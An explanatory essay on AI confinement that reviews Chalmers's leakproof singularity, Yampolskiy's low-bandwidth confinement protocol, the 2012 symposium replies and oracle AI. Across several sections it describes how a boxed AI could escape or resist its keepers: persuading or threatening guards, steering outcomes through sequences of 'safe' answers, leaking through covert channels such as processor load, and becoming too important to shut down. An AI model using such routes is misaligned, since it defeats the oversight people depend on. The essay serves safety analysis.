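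A person can train a mouse to press a lever only by watching it and rewarding it at the right moments. An AI that can't detect its keepers' reactions lacks this feedback. It would have to plan everything in advance from a theory of what its observers are like, and the keepers have tried to deny it the evidence for such a theory. A mind far beyond ours might still succeed, but the comparison with a mouse doesn't show that success is "almost certain".

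The keepers may never face an AI++. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence of it does not overcome the case for scepticism. If Thorstad is right, keepers might work for a long time with the kind of systems Chalmers considered more manageable.

### The cost of simulating a world

The host computer limits any intelligence explosion inside the simulation. Chalmers admitted that simulating something like an entire physical world would also take an enormous amount of processing. If the inhabitants' brains were simulated down to their microphysics, the load would be far greater than for other kinds of AI.

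Chalmers also suggested a design that needs less computing power, similar to that of video games. One process simulates a world with simple physics, and separate processes run the minds of its inhabitants. The inhabitants would find no brains when they examined their own bodies. Chalmers thought they would probably become Cartesian dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the physical world, and in a way they would be right, because their minds would run outside the simulated physics.

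The design that needs less computation makes self-improvement harder, because the inhabitants cannot access the processes that produce their thoughts. They could build computers inside their world and develop AI on those, but that brings back the overhead of simulation. If the host needs 1,000 operations to simulate one operation of an inner computer, a program on that computer runs at a thousandth of the speed it would have on the host. On a computer simulated inside the inner one, with the same overhead, it would run at a millionth of that speed. Alternatively, the keepers could let the inhabitants monitor and reprogram their own cognitive processes directly.

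Chalmers thought these limits had some benefit. If an intelligence explosion can't get far inside the virtual world, people can study early systems without worrying that one will start. But the limits also reduce what people can get out of the virtual world. He also doubted that people would be in a position to impose such constraints, since commercial and military competition tends to favour ignoring them. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

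### Slowing the clock and opening the door

Chalmers sums up the paper's practical advice in seven maxims. The first three concern the AI itself: start with AI based on human brains if possible, otherwise give it human-friendly values, and make the first systems averse to creating successors. The other four are to go slow, create AI in virtual worlds, allow no red pills, and minimise input. Wood's summary of the talk gave the last maxim as "no external input", and the softer wording fits Chalmers's admission that some information will always get in.

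The keepers would eventually have to decide what to do with the systems they had been watching, and Chalmers suggested that this might happen when the inhabitants begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves. If the keepers don't like what they see, they can leave the systems in isolation. He thought that switching the simulation off might be out of the question, because if the inhabitants are conscious, doing so would be a form of genocide. His position may have hardened since the talk, as Budden quoted an account in which the keepers would "terminate undesirable intelligences".

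Chalmers proposed slowing the simulation's clock instead, while people work on different systems in other virtual worlds. This would reverse the speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner, and the inhabitants would notice nothing as long as everything in their world slowed together. He did not discuss how slowing the clock almost to a stop differs morally from saving the simulation's state and turning the computer off, with the option of restarting it.

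Slowing the clock also leaves the inhabitants confined. MINT Research's review *AI Welfare* reports that Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) count boxing and shutdown among the safety measures that conflict with the welfare of AI systems.

If the systems seem benign and helpful, Chalmers would remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication, then connecting the systems to bodies or machines in our world and letting them read and change their own code. He claimed only that this might give people some control over the intelligence explosion.

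The first stage already gives up much of the protection. Once the keepers start a conversation, the AI knows that they exist and can learn from their answers, so they must judge it correctly before they say anything. If they change their minds, they can restore a copy of the AI saved before the conversation, but they will still remember what the AI told them.

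## What did Yampolskiy propose in "Leakproofing the Singularity"?

Chalmers said little about how engineers would build his virtual world, or what form the first messages between its inhabitants and the people running it should take. In 2012, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to define the leakproof singularity as a security problem. He also proposed a protocol, a set of rules for what may pass between a confined AI and the people outside.

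### The AI Confinement Problem

Yampolskiy defined the AI Confinement Problem as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without permission from a "confinement authority". An AI that breaks the confinement protocol has escaped. The definition borrows heavily from Lampson's but changes the parties.

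| | Lampson | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Thing confined | Any program | An intelligent agent |
| What it must not do | Pass information to any program except its caller | Exchange information with the outside without permission |
| Who sets the limits | The customer | The confinement authority |
| Name for a failure | A leak | An escape |

In Yampolskiy's definition, "exchange" covers information going in as well as out, as Chalmers wanted. Lampson's customer could safely receive any output from the tax calculator, but Yampolskiy's version has no safe recipient, so somebody has to decide what information the AI may give to anyone.

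Taken literally, this definition does not cover the kind of escape people had debated most. If a gatekeeper has the authority to connect the AI to the internet and the AI persuades her to do it, she has authorised the exchange and the AI has broken no rule. All of Yudkowsky's wins were voluntary releases of this kind. Giving the authority to an organisation instead would make a release by a single guard unauthorised, but the AI might then persuade the organisation.

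The definition is also too broad, because a single unauthorised bit counts as an escape even if the AI stays where it is and nobody acts on the bit. This gives an engineer testing a communication line a clear criterion for failure, but it is less helpful for judging how much danger the failure has caused.

### What he found wrong with earlier proposals

Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. The paradox in the title is the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". A machine told to make all people happy might kill everyone, because then nobody would be unhappy. The survey also reports Steve Omohundro's argument that intelligent machines will try to acquire resources and protect themselves. A confined machine would therefore have a motive to escape that Vinge's house-arrest argument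 left out, since most of the world's resources are outside the box.

Yampolskiy reported a general consensus that nobody could maintain confinement, and quoted Vinge's argument as an example. He agreed with Chalmers that an AI in a virtual world is safer than one in a robot body, and that a perfectly sealed virtual world is pointless.

Yampolskiy judged Yudkowsky's AI-box games very differently in two 2012 papers. In the survey, he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to discredit the AI box and had demonstrated that even human-level intelligence is enough to get out. In "Leakproofing the Singularity", he called the same games unscientific and "explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". The second judgement is fairer about how often gatekeepers would fail, but even one release refutes the claim that no one could ever be persuaded to let the AI out.

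The survey also considers Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a chain of AI systems, each monitoring one slightly more capable than itself, with people at the bottom. This is a more detailed version of Drexler's suggestion that AI systems could control one another. Armstrong admitted that meaning might get lost between links, or that a link might misjudge the more intelligent system above it. Yampolskiy thought the chain replaced a very difficult problem with a harder one.

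Yampolskiy also saw problems with the alternatives to confinement. A ban on AI research would have to be global, and there is no global government to pass or enforce it. He thought giving an AI a lasting wish to be friendly to people was very likely to work if done correctly, but nobody knew how to do it. Confinement appealed to him partly because it might give researchers time to find out.

### Guards without minds

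Yampolskiy listed several sources of danger: manipulation of people, misuse of the computer's own resources, undiscovered physics, effects that mainstream science rejects, and outside causes that might set the AI free. He added information leaking in as a separate concern.

A security engineer would recognise the first two and the outside causes, but nobody can test a confinement system against undiscovered physics. Lampson's case for a trustworthy supervisor depended on a finite list of channels, and no designer can finish a list that must include unknown physics. Yampolskiy also set a low bar for what might count as such physics. His survey mentions experiments said to show human consciousness affecting random number generators, and he expresses no doubt about them, though few scientists accept the result.

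Yampolskiy also took a broad view of manipulation. An AI could upset a guard with the truth, for example by showing a religious guard contradictions in his scripture that he had never noticed, until he questioned the purpose of his life. Yampolskiy also cited a thought experiment by Armstrong in which the AI threatens to simulate a huge number of exact copies of its guard and torture them unless he releases it. The guard then has to wonder whether he is one of the copies.

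Yampolskiy proposed that unintelligent programs, instead of people, supervise, maintain and interact with the AI, with no option to release it. The AI couldn't manipulate such a program by making it doubt its religion or threatening it with torture. But the program could have bugs, and finding bugs is the task at which a fast mind has its greatest advantage. People would also have to write and repair the program, and the AI's answers could persuade them to change it.

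A mindless guard program works best when the AI is allowed to say very little, because the program can then be simple. A program that relays free conversation in both directions would be large and hard to check. One that accepts a single 0 or 1, discards everything else and passes the digit on could be small enough for engineers to prove correct, as others have done with a whole operating-system kernel.

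### Levels of communication

Yampolskiy graded confinement by setting separate limits on an AI's input and output. Keepers could give an AI a whole library but let it answer only yes or no, or let an AI that knows very little write at length. The scale runs from unrestricted communication, which amounts to a free AI, to no communication at all.

The permitted form of an answer determines how much information it can carry. A 400-character paragraph holds about 3,200 bits, and a choice among eight options holds three. The survey mentions "yes", "no" and "unknown" as a possible answer format for an oracle AI, and a choice among those holds about 1.6 bits. Yampolskiy warned that open-ended questions give the AI an opportunity for social engineering, and he wanted answers that carry only a few bits.

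If the keepers ask ten yes-or-no questions a day, the AI can send 3,650 bits in a year, or about 456 characters of text. At that rate, copying a one-gigabyte program would take more than two million years. Limiting the number of questions and the size of each answer caps the total information the answers can carry, so the keepers know the maximum in advance. The Orange Book's limits, by contrast, apply to bits per second.

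This calculation holds only if nothing else about the answer can vary. If the AI may reply at any second within an hour, its choice of second could carry almost twelve more bits. To prevent this, the keepers would have to apply Lampson's enforcement rule and release every answer at a fixed time.

Restricting input is harder than restricting output, because a question that can be usefully answered in one bit may take many pages to ask. To ask which of two cancer drugs to test first, the keepers have to tell the AI something about the drugs, the disease and the patients' bodies. They would also reveal that they make medicines and want help. Over a year of such questions, an AI limited to one bit of output could still learn a great deal about its keepers.

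### What makes a question safe?

Yampolskiy defines a safe question as one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. In the full protocol, the question must also have only two possible answers, and the people asking must consider them equally likely. A group of experts could review each question before it goes to the AI.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the one that works. She asks the AI which to try first, because starting with the wrong one would delay the cure by about three years.

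By guessing, she would wait 4.5 years on average. An AI that knows the answer and tells the truth reduces this to three years. One that knows the answer and lies raises it to six. If the AI is right with probability *p*, then

expected wait = 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p* years,

which is better than guessing only if *p* is greater than one half.

Yampolskiy argued that the question is safe because the AI's help can speed up progress but can't change the outcome. He wrote that it is like being a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test. Even a lying AI can't make her wait longer than she might have by guessing wrong on her own. But it would make the longer wait certain, whereas a guess would carry only a one-in-two chance of it. For a common disease, a three-year delay would lead to many deaths.

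The example still has a strength. The scientist devised both treatments herself and will test the one she chooses, so unlike Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, she never has to carry out instructions she doesn't understand. If the AI lies to her, a failed trial will eventually expose the wrong answer.

The protocol also answers part of Chalmers's complaint that a tight seal is pointless, because even a few bits of output can be useful. Suppose there are 16 candidate cures, one of which works, and each takes three years to test. Testing them one after another takes 25.5 years on average. Four yes-or-no answers can identify the right one, since each halves the number of candidates, and the scientist then needs only three years to test it.

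But this larger example stretches the definition. The scientist might need 48 years to find the answer, which is longer than most careers. The more time an answer saves, the less it means to say that a human could have found it unaided. Questions with exactly two equally likely answers may also be rare in practice. Two treatments that seem equally likely to work can differ in cost, side effects, or what else people could do with the technology, and an AI might prefer one for such reasons.

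### Twenty safe questions in a row

Reviewing each question separately can miss the combined effect of the answers. Suppose a laboratory lets the AI settle its next twenty decisions, each between two options that the experts consider equally good. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers. If just one leads to disaster, a laboratory that chose by coin toss would reach it about once in a million tries. An AI that could predict the outcome of every sequence could choose the disastrous one every time, even though each question had passed review.

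Such an AI would resemble the lucky guesser, except that its guesses would serve its own ends. It would need extraordinary foresight, because the laboratory's choices interact with other events in the world. The keepers could also make steering harder by making some of the decisions at random. If they tossed a coin for ten of the twenty decisions, the AI's chance of reaching the one sequence it wanted would fall to one in 1,024, but the keepers would lose about half the benefit of asking it.

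A simpler danger is that the AI's success could lead its keepers to relax the limits on its answers. A guesser would get thirty answers right in a row only about once in a billion attempts, so after such a run the keepers would know that they had a remarkable adviser, but not whether it was benign. They would be tempted to ask a question with four possible answers, then one with a hundred, then one that needs a paragraph. No rule about the form of answers can stop the people who made it from relaxing it. In slides on containing AI, Babcock classes an interface limited to a few bits or a multiple-choice answer as the strictest policy and a burdensome one, and that burden gives keepers a constant reason to loosen it.

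### Which parts rest on security practice?

Yampolskiy believed that his communication protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had a complete description of it. This is a sound standard. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, so its security must depend only on the key.

Yampolskiy departed from that standard elsewhere by recommending that the keepers obscure the AI's source code and hardware configuration. Obscurity may slow an attacker down, but designers can't measure by how much, and it stops working permanently once the AI learns the secret. It does little harm as an extra layer, but it doesn't support the claim of verifiable security, which has to rest on the narrow channel.

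Yampolskiy also wanted important parts of the AI's program to stay encrypted while running. This would use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simpler method illustrates the idea. If Lampson's customer adds a different secret number to each of her income figures, the tax calculator can total the disguised figures, and she can subtract the secret numbers to get the true total. The calculator cannot leak her income because it receives only the disguised figures. In 2009, Craig Gentry showed how to do arbitrary calculations on encrypted data, which solves much of Lampson's original problem.

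Yampolskiy reversed the method, using it to hide the AI's workings from the AI itself. The AI could run the encrypted parts, and perhaps even use them to improve itself, but could not study them. Encrypting the whole program would greatly restrict what the AI could do to its host machine, but the early methods were far too slow for a large program. The keepers would also still have to decrypt the AI's answers to read them, and those answers could mislead them.

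Other measures came directly from how security engineers handle malicious software. Hot Air's March 2012 article *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* describes a virtual machine (a simulated computer that limits a program's access to the real one), no internet connection, a slowed processor, regular resets and the power switch. Resets can enforce Lampson's no-memory rule, and a slower processor reduces the advantage of Vinge's fast prisoner.

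A virtual machine may not stop an AI from signalling in Morse code with a cooling fan, although the same account claims it would. The virtual machine can deny the AI direct control of the fan, but the fan also responds to how hard the processor is working, which the AI affects by thinking. The AI could therefore signal through the system's load, a covert channel Lampson described.

Yampolskiy also proposed a warning sign for "hazardous intelligent software", like those for radiation and biological hazards. A sign on a laboratory door warns people who enter, but it doesn't stay with the program when someone copies it. A label enforced by the operating system, as in the Bell–LaPadula model, would be more effective. Both require someone to know that the software is hazardous, but people often confine software in order to find that out.

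The narrow channel, the mindless relay, the resets and the virtual machine all have precedents, and engineers could build and test them now. But nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would respond to them. Nobody has observed whether safe questions stay safe over a long series, or whether keepers would go on asking only safe ones, so claims about either are also guesses.

### A little more time

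Yampolskiy called the protocol verifiably secure but concluded that secure confinement was unlikely over the long term. Both claims can be true, because a line that carries only one bit does not protect against bribed staff, flawed hardware or a change of policy. He hoped that the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution, though three years later he titled a book chapter on the subject "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem (and Solution)".

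In the survey, Yampolskiy compared confinement to prisons, which make society safer even though some people have escaped from maximum-security ones. He added that nobody had proved mathematically that confining a superintelligence is impossible. The prison comparison is only partly encouraging, because police can usually catch an escaped prisoner, but an escaped superintelligence might leave nobody able to catch it.

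Imperfect confinement can still be worth having. If it has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, regardless of how long it has lasted, it has a 35 per cent chance of holding for ten years. Better engineering that halved the yearly risk would raise that chance to 60 per cent. But a real AI might learn from failed escape attempts or become more capable, which would increase the yearly risk over time.

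The extra time helps only if people use it to solve the underlying problem, and only if everyone who builds such a machine confines it. Yampolskiy rejected a ban on AI research because some rogue scientist could always ignore it, but that scientist could also ignore a confinement protocol. His proposal therefore gives the most protection if the few groups able to build a superintelligence are all careful.

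Yampolskiy hoped that computer-security researchers would take over designing confinement protocols and proving them secure. His survey gives a practical reason to expect this, since research on network security, encryption, computer viruses and hidden messages was "well funded and highly publishable". Some researchers did take up the work. Babcock and colleagues included limits on communication in their 2017 guidelines, though as a tool for testing AI rather than a lasting solution. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) announced Guillotine, a design for sandboxing powerful AI models on isolated hardware with built-in fail-safes. Yampolskiy (2022) himself went on to argue that no method can fully control advanced AI.

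## How did the other contributors to the 2012 symposium respond?

Yampolskiy wrote his paper for a symposium on Chalmers's article, and almost none of the other contributors wrote about confinement. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the symposium's 26 commentaries, by 28 people, in two issues in 2012. The publisher, Imprint Academic, lists thirteen of them in the first issue. Nine of the contributors were philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The others included an economist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers.

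In his reply, Chalmers sorted the commentaries by their main subject:

| Main subject | Commentaries |
|---|---|
| Whether AI or a singularity will come | 12 |
| How to manage a singularity | 3 |
| What a singularity would be like | 3 |
| Consciousness | 3 |
| Personal identity | 3 |
| Links to science fiction and theology | 2 |

Yampolskiy's commentary is one of three on how to manage a singularity. The other two, by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, propose alternatives to a sealed world. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), linked only three commentaries to the leakproof section of Chalmers's article: Yampolskiy's, Hanson's and one by Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics. Most of the others matter to confinement only because they dispute an assumption in the argument.

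### Is a superintelligence coming at all?

Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics about the singularity and four wholehearted believers, with most of the rest leaning towards belief.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the sceptics, objected that if improvements shrink from one generation to the next, the total gain approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this case because they require each generation to exceed the one before by at least some fixed amount δ. The total gain after *n* generations is then at least *n*δ, which grows without limit. This answers the formal objection, but it leaves open whether each system could build a successor that much better.

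The claim that an intelligence explosion could happen rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator concentrated on it. He passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers and sets off a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and machine designers might face the same difficulty. The dispute has continued. Thorstad has criticised the growth assumptions, and the forum post *rebooting the singularity* announces a paper, written with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, that answers recent sceptics.

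Chalmers also had a fallback argument in case McDermott was right about limits. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so if the being worked by running such people faster, each would think about 158 times as fast as Vinge's prisoner. Chalmers thought this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. Vinge might have disagreed, since he doubted that any amount of speed would give a dog human insight. McDermott was sceptical about AI++ but allowed that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, so the keepers could still have to guard hundreds of prisoners more intelligent than any human.

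The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can, and concluded that AI will never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that ordinary computation seems to leave plenty of room for intelligence greater than ours, since it may already cover every level from mice to Einstein. He added that the mathematical limit applies only to a system working with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs, so an AI that could manipulate physical processes might get round it.

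A sealed AI could not use that workaround, because it has only digital inputs and outputs. If Bringsjord were right about what superintelligence requires, sealing an AI would prevent it from ever becoming superintelligent. But he gave no reason to think that any human is near the limit of what ordinary computers can do, so the people confining an AI would be unwise to rely on this.

Another sceptic, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, argued that people could not design something more intelligent than themselves without complete knowledge of their own psychology. Chalmers replied that people might copy a brain, or let intelligence evolve, without understanding the result. If so, the builders could not infer the system's intentions from its design, so they would have more reason to confine it while they studied it.

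Daniel Dennett devoted most of his commentary to consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. This objection has little force against confinement, because the keeper of a confined system specifically wants to know how good it is at influencing humans.

Hanson expected superintelligence, but thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting because ordinary growth would lead there anyway. One of his examples was the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that 300 years at this rate would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best. But Hanson was mainly concerned with what a whole civilisation's people and machines can do together. If intelligence grows that way, there may be no single system to confine.

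### Could a mind become superintelligent inside a sealed world?

Heylighen reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued that intelligence depends on rapid exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only in a network of humans, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. According to Awret, Heylighen also held that confining an AI to a virtual environment would greatly reduce its abilities, because no simulation can reproduce senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years.

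Heylighen's argument challenges the leakproof plan more directly than general doubts about AI do. If he is right, the virtual world is safe but useless, because nothing in it becomes very intelligent.

Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, designers can supply them by putting the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. Only the second option would keep the AI sealed off from our world, but a rich simulated environment modelled on ours would need more computing power and contain many clues about us.

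The rapid exchange that Heylighen considers necessary is compatible with a low-bandwidth channel to the keepers if a simulation can stand in for the outside world. The AI could exchange billions of bits a second with its virtual surroundings while the keepers receive one bit a day. Heylighen's argument also concerns how intelligence arises, and doesn't show that a system that became intelligent in contact with our world would lose that intelligence once sealed in. It is therefore a stronger objection to Chalmers's plan to grow an AI inside a virtual world than to Yampolskiy's protocol, which could restrict a system built elsewhere.

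The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article and wanted to work out what an intelligence explosion would look like. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he identified fixed computing power as a different obstacle to an explosion inside a sealed virtual world. He thought an explosion implausible under that limit, even if the world's inhabitants kept improving their algorithms. They could still develop new inventions, fashions and art, and their society might suddenly change or collapse.

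For an explosion, the inhabitants need more and better computers, which somebody has to build in the physical world. In Hutter's account the inhabitants supply the blueprints, and factories outside build from them at an ever faster pace, while ordinary people play a shrinking part. This is the example of Alice on an industrial scale. The keepers can intervene by refusing to build the hardware. Chalmers had said that the host computer would limit an explosion. Hutter went further, suggesting that a world with no influence on its own hardware would have no explosion at all, though he offered this as a judgement, not a proof.

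### Would it want to get out?

Neither Chalmers's reply nor Awret's overview mentions a contributor who argued that a confined superintelligence would be content to stay confined. The physicist Frank Tipler came closest, in a commentary that calls the goodness of the singularity inevitable. Awret reports his claim that an AI+ must be honest to produce good science. An honest AI would be easier to guard because its keepers could ask whether it wanted to leave, but it might answer yes. A system could also be honest about its scientific data without being truthful to its keepers about other things.

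Hutter gave a reason to expect that agents in a virtual world would not be content. If they compete, those whose goal is to acquire computing resources will tend to get more of them. These agents will spread and the others will perish, until most of those left are agents that want resources and avoid hostility only when it doesn't benefit them. This could happen even if the designers didn't deliberately give any agent this goal. The agents would at first compete for resources inside their own world, and would have a motive to reach ours only if they discovered that it existed and contained computers.

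Hutter also thought that agents in such competition would come to resemble AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, as far as their resources allowed. AIXI chooses whatever actions bring the greatest expected reward across all the environments it might be in. No real computer can run it, because it needs unlimited computing power.

He then tentatively described how such an agent would behave. It would probably listen to a teacher, improve itself, and copy itself if copies served its goals. It would probably also manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. Any confined system whose keepers hand out its rewards has a reason to influence them, even if it has no reason to leave.

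### Contracts or a nanny instead of a seal

Hanson compared the conflict between people and superintelligent machines to that between older and younger generations. Old people already depend on younger and more capable people to honour their pensions, and they often want the young to keep up their customs. Hanson proposed contracts in which the older generation pays the younger to preserve certain loyalties. He thought this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that no future machine could have bad values.

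Chalmers raised two objections, both based on the difference in power between people and machines. People may not have enough to offer machines that could gain more by ignoring them, and the machines may have little reason to respect human law. Hanson had suggested that if contracts hold the machines' own society together, they may fear that breaking some will weaken the rest. But they could keep their contracts with each other and break the ones with us. Chalmers pointed to the history of invading and indigenous societies, where even a shared human nature did not ensure respect for existing laws. He concluded that contracts would work only if the machines' values were already close enough to ours.

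Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system slightly more intelligent than humans that would watch the world and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Awret quotes him as saying it could do this forever, or until people understand how to go ahead safely. The nanny would need surveillance powers, so nobody could confine it in the usual sense. It would restrict human researchers instead, and those researchers would have to be sure of its values before switching it on.

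Chalmers thought the idea of a nanny AI deserved serious consideration, but he worried about timing. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He expected that by the time somebody had built a nanny at one level of intelligence, somebody else would have built an ordinary AI at the next level, making the nanny obsolete.

Whether a nanny AI could stop more advanced systems depends on how long it takes to turn an AI into a nanny. If each new level of AI takes three years and the conversion takes one, the nanny has two years to stop the next system before it is surpassed. If the conversion takes four years, the nanny arrives too late. Chalmers suggested that an enormous worldwide project might stay ahead, but a single group that broke away could ruin it.

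### Would outsiders recognise an intelligence explosion?

Hutter doubted that people who used a leakproof simulation to study superintelligence safely would understand what they saw. He distinguished an outward explosion, which turns ever more matter into computers, from an inward one, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute ever more efficiently. People near an outward explosion could only flee, and would eventually fail to escape. They would be safe from an inward one but unable to understand it.

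Hutter imagined outsiders watching an inward explosion. They could follow events at first, but as the virtual society sped up, they would have to record it and watch in slow motion. If it ran 1,000 times faster than our world, a viewer watching at the inhabitants' pace would fall 999 days further behind each day. Eventually the outsiders could not record everything and would have to settle for rough statistics or measurements of heat. He compared the result to a black hole seen from a safe distance, an interesting physical object that no longer looks like a society.

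The computer's owners could slow the simulation down, as Chalmers had suggested, but that would not help with minds that people could not understand at any speed.

Hutter also supported his conclusion with information theory. Compression shortens a file by finding patterns in it and describing them briefly. A file that nobody can shorten further has no patterns left, so it looks like random noise. A highly intelligent society would have good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory, so it might look like noise from outside.

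The argument probably proves less than it seems to. The inhabitants must be able to read their own files, so the means of decoding them is somewhere in the simulation, where the keepers might find it. The keepers could also watch what the inhabitants do without reading the files. Still, a society that looked like noise would defeat Chalmers's test for benign behaviour, because the keepers could not tell a peaceful civilisation from a plan to deceive them.

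Hutter thought the inhabitants might not notice an explosion either. If everything in their world speeds up equally, their thoughts keep pace with their surroundings and nothing seems to change. They would notice the difference only if they could see our world, because we would seem to slow down. Hutter suspected that a mind that speeds up alone, like Vinge's prisoner, could achieve only so much by extra thinking with so little incoming information.

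It is also possible that intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter and a colleague had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it from 0 to 1 by averaging an agent's expected performance, with more weight on simpler environments. AIXI has the highest possible score. Whether progress towards such a limit looks like an explosion depends partly on the scale. Hutter gave the example of chess programs whose intelligence *I* approaches the maximum of 1. On that scale nothing dramatic happens. But if people measure intelligence as

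1 / (1 − *I*),

then a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 becomes a rise from 10 to 100, and the score goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. The moves on the board are the same in both cases.

If humans are fairly close to the limit of intelligence, a superintelligence would differ from us mainly in speed and information. Its keepers could then understand slow-motion recordings and might be able to check what they were watching. Hutter doubted that humans are so close to the limit but could not rule it out.

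Chalmers was more inclined to think that both the inhabitants and outsiders would notice something. He expected even an inward explosion to have effects outside. Inside, some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those, and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. But he agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process. He did not say what this would mean for keepers who must decide whether to release the system.

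### What did Chalmers keep of the leakproof ideal?

In his reply, Chalmers does not withdraw the claim that a leakproof singularity is impossible or pointless, but he adds a point in response to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz (2012) used Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which simulated beings may greatly outnumber others, so that we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz suggested that our creators would destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them, which would put us in the position of the confined AI.

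Chalmers replied that superintelligent scientists would probably leave most of their simulations unobserved. They might run millions of universes overnight and collect only statistics at the end. He still thought observed simulations posed the greatest danger, so by leaving ours unobserved, the scientists could perhaps prevent leaks well enough to have little to fear from us.

This gives an unwatched simulation a use, which his original argument had seemed to rule out. Reading the statistics is still an observation, but it can reveal very little. If the scientists run a million universes and read only how many produced intelligent life, they receive about 20 bits of information. The inhabitants of any one universe can change the count by at most one, unless those in many universes reason alike and act together.

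Human keepers could learn scientific facts in the same way, with much less risk of manipulation than if they watched individual inhabitants. But they could not use the method to determine whether a particular system was safe to release, and Chalmers did not propose it for that purpose. He was also describing superintelligent keepers.

In his reply to Yampolskiy, Chalmers praised the paper and had little to add to its analysis, but he wasn't sure he agreed that keepers should never release an AI, even one they believe to be benign. He thought somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it would presumably be better if the first one was benign.

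On this reasoning, the keepers should compare their system with the one likely to get out if they wait. Suppose they are 69 per cent confident that theirs is benign, and think a rival's untested system has a 10 per cent chance of being benign. Releasing theirs looks better if the rival is about to act and the first system out will keep its lead, though it still carries a 31 per cent risk that the system is dangerous. If the rival is five years away, the keepers may do better to spend four of those years improving their test.

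## Can a confined AI be useful without being dangerous?

People who never release a confined AI need another way to benefit from it. The usual proposal is an oracle AI, which stays confined and only answers questions. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, by his colleague Stuart Armstrong, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to fulfil their owners' wishes, and with sovereign AI, which acts on its own goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined methods for controlling an oracle at greater length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI, though they thought it might be safer than an unrestricted one.

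### What makes an oracle safer?

An AI that is free to act could do any harm an oracle can do through people, and it could also do harm directly. A well-built box leaves an oracle with little besides persuasion and trickery. Armstrong recommended crude barriers over sophisticated ones, because an AI without limbs might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't break down a wall.

He also argued that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe acting AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an acting AI to share their own values, and fully describing those values would take an enormous amount of detail. But they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately.

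A drawback of this argument is that an oracle that serves every group equally well gives no protection against a malicious owner. Accuracy also requires more judgement than the description suggests. An oracle might accurately report that a drug cures a disease but omit that it causes blindness. To be useful, it has to identify which omissions people would mind.

Armstrong saw two dangers that confinement can't prevent. An oracle could supply brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off, whatever it does. This dependence doesn't require deception, and it grows as the answers improve. A hospital could easily disconnect an adviser that is right slightly more often than its doctors, but would struggle to disconnect one that has planned every operation for ten years.

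### How much can an answer carry?

Armstrong suggested limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would make persuasion much slower. The table shows how quickly the number of possible answers grows when the keepers allow longer ones. The last column assumes a line that carries ten bits a day.

| Output | Bits | Messages it can distinguish | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 | 2.4 hours |
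| A probability to three decimal places | about 10 | 1,001 | 1 day |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 days |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | a number with about 7,200 digits | 6.6 years |
| A one-megabyte design | 8,000,000 | a number with about 2.4 million digits | about 2,190 years |

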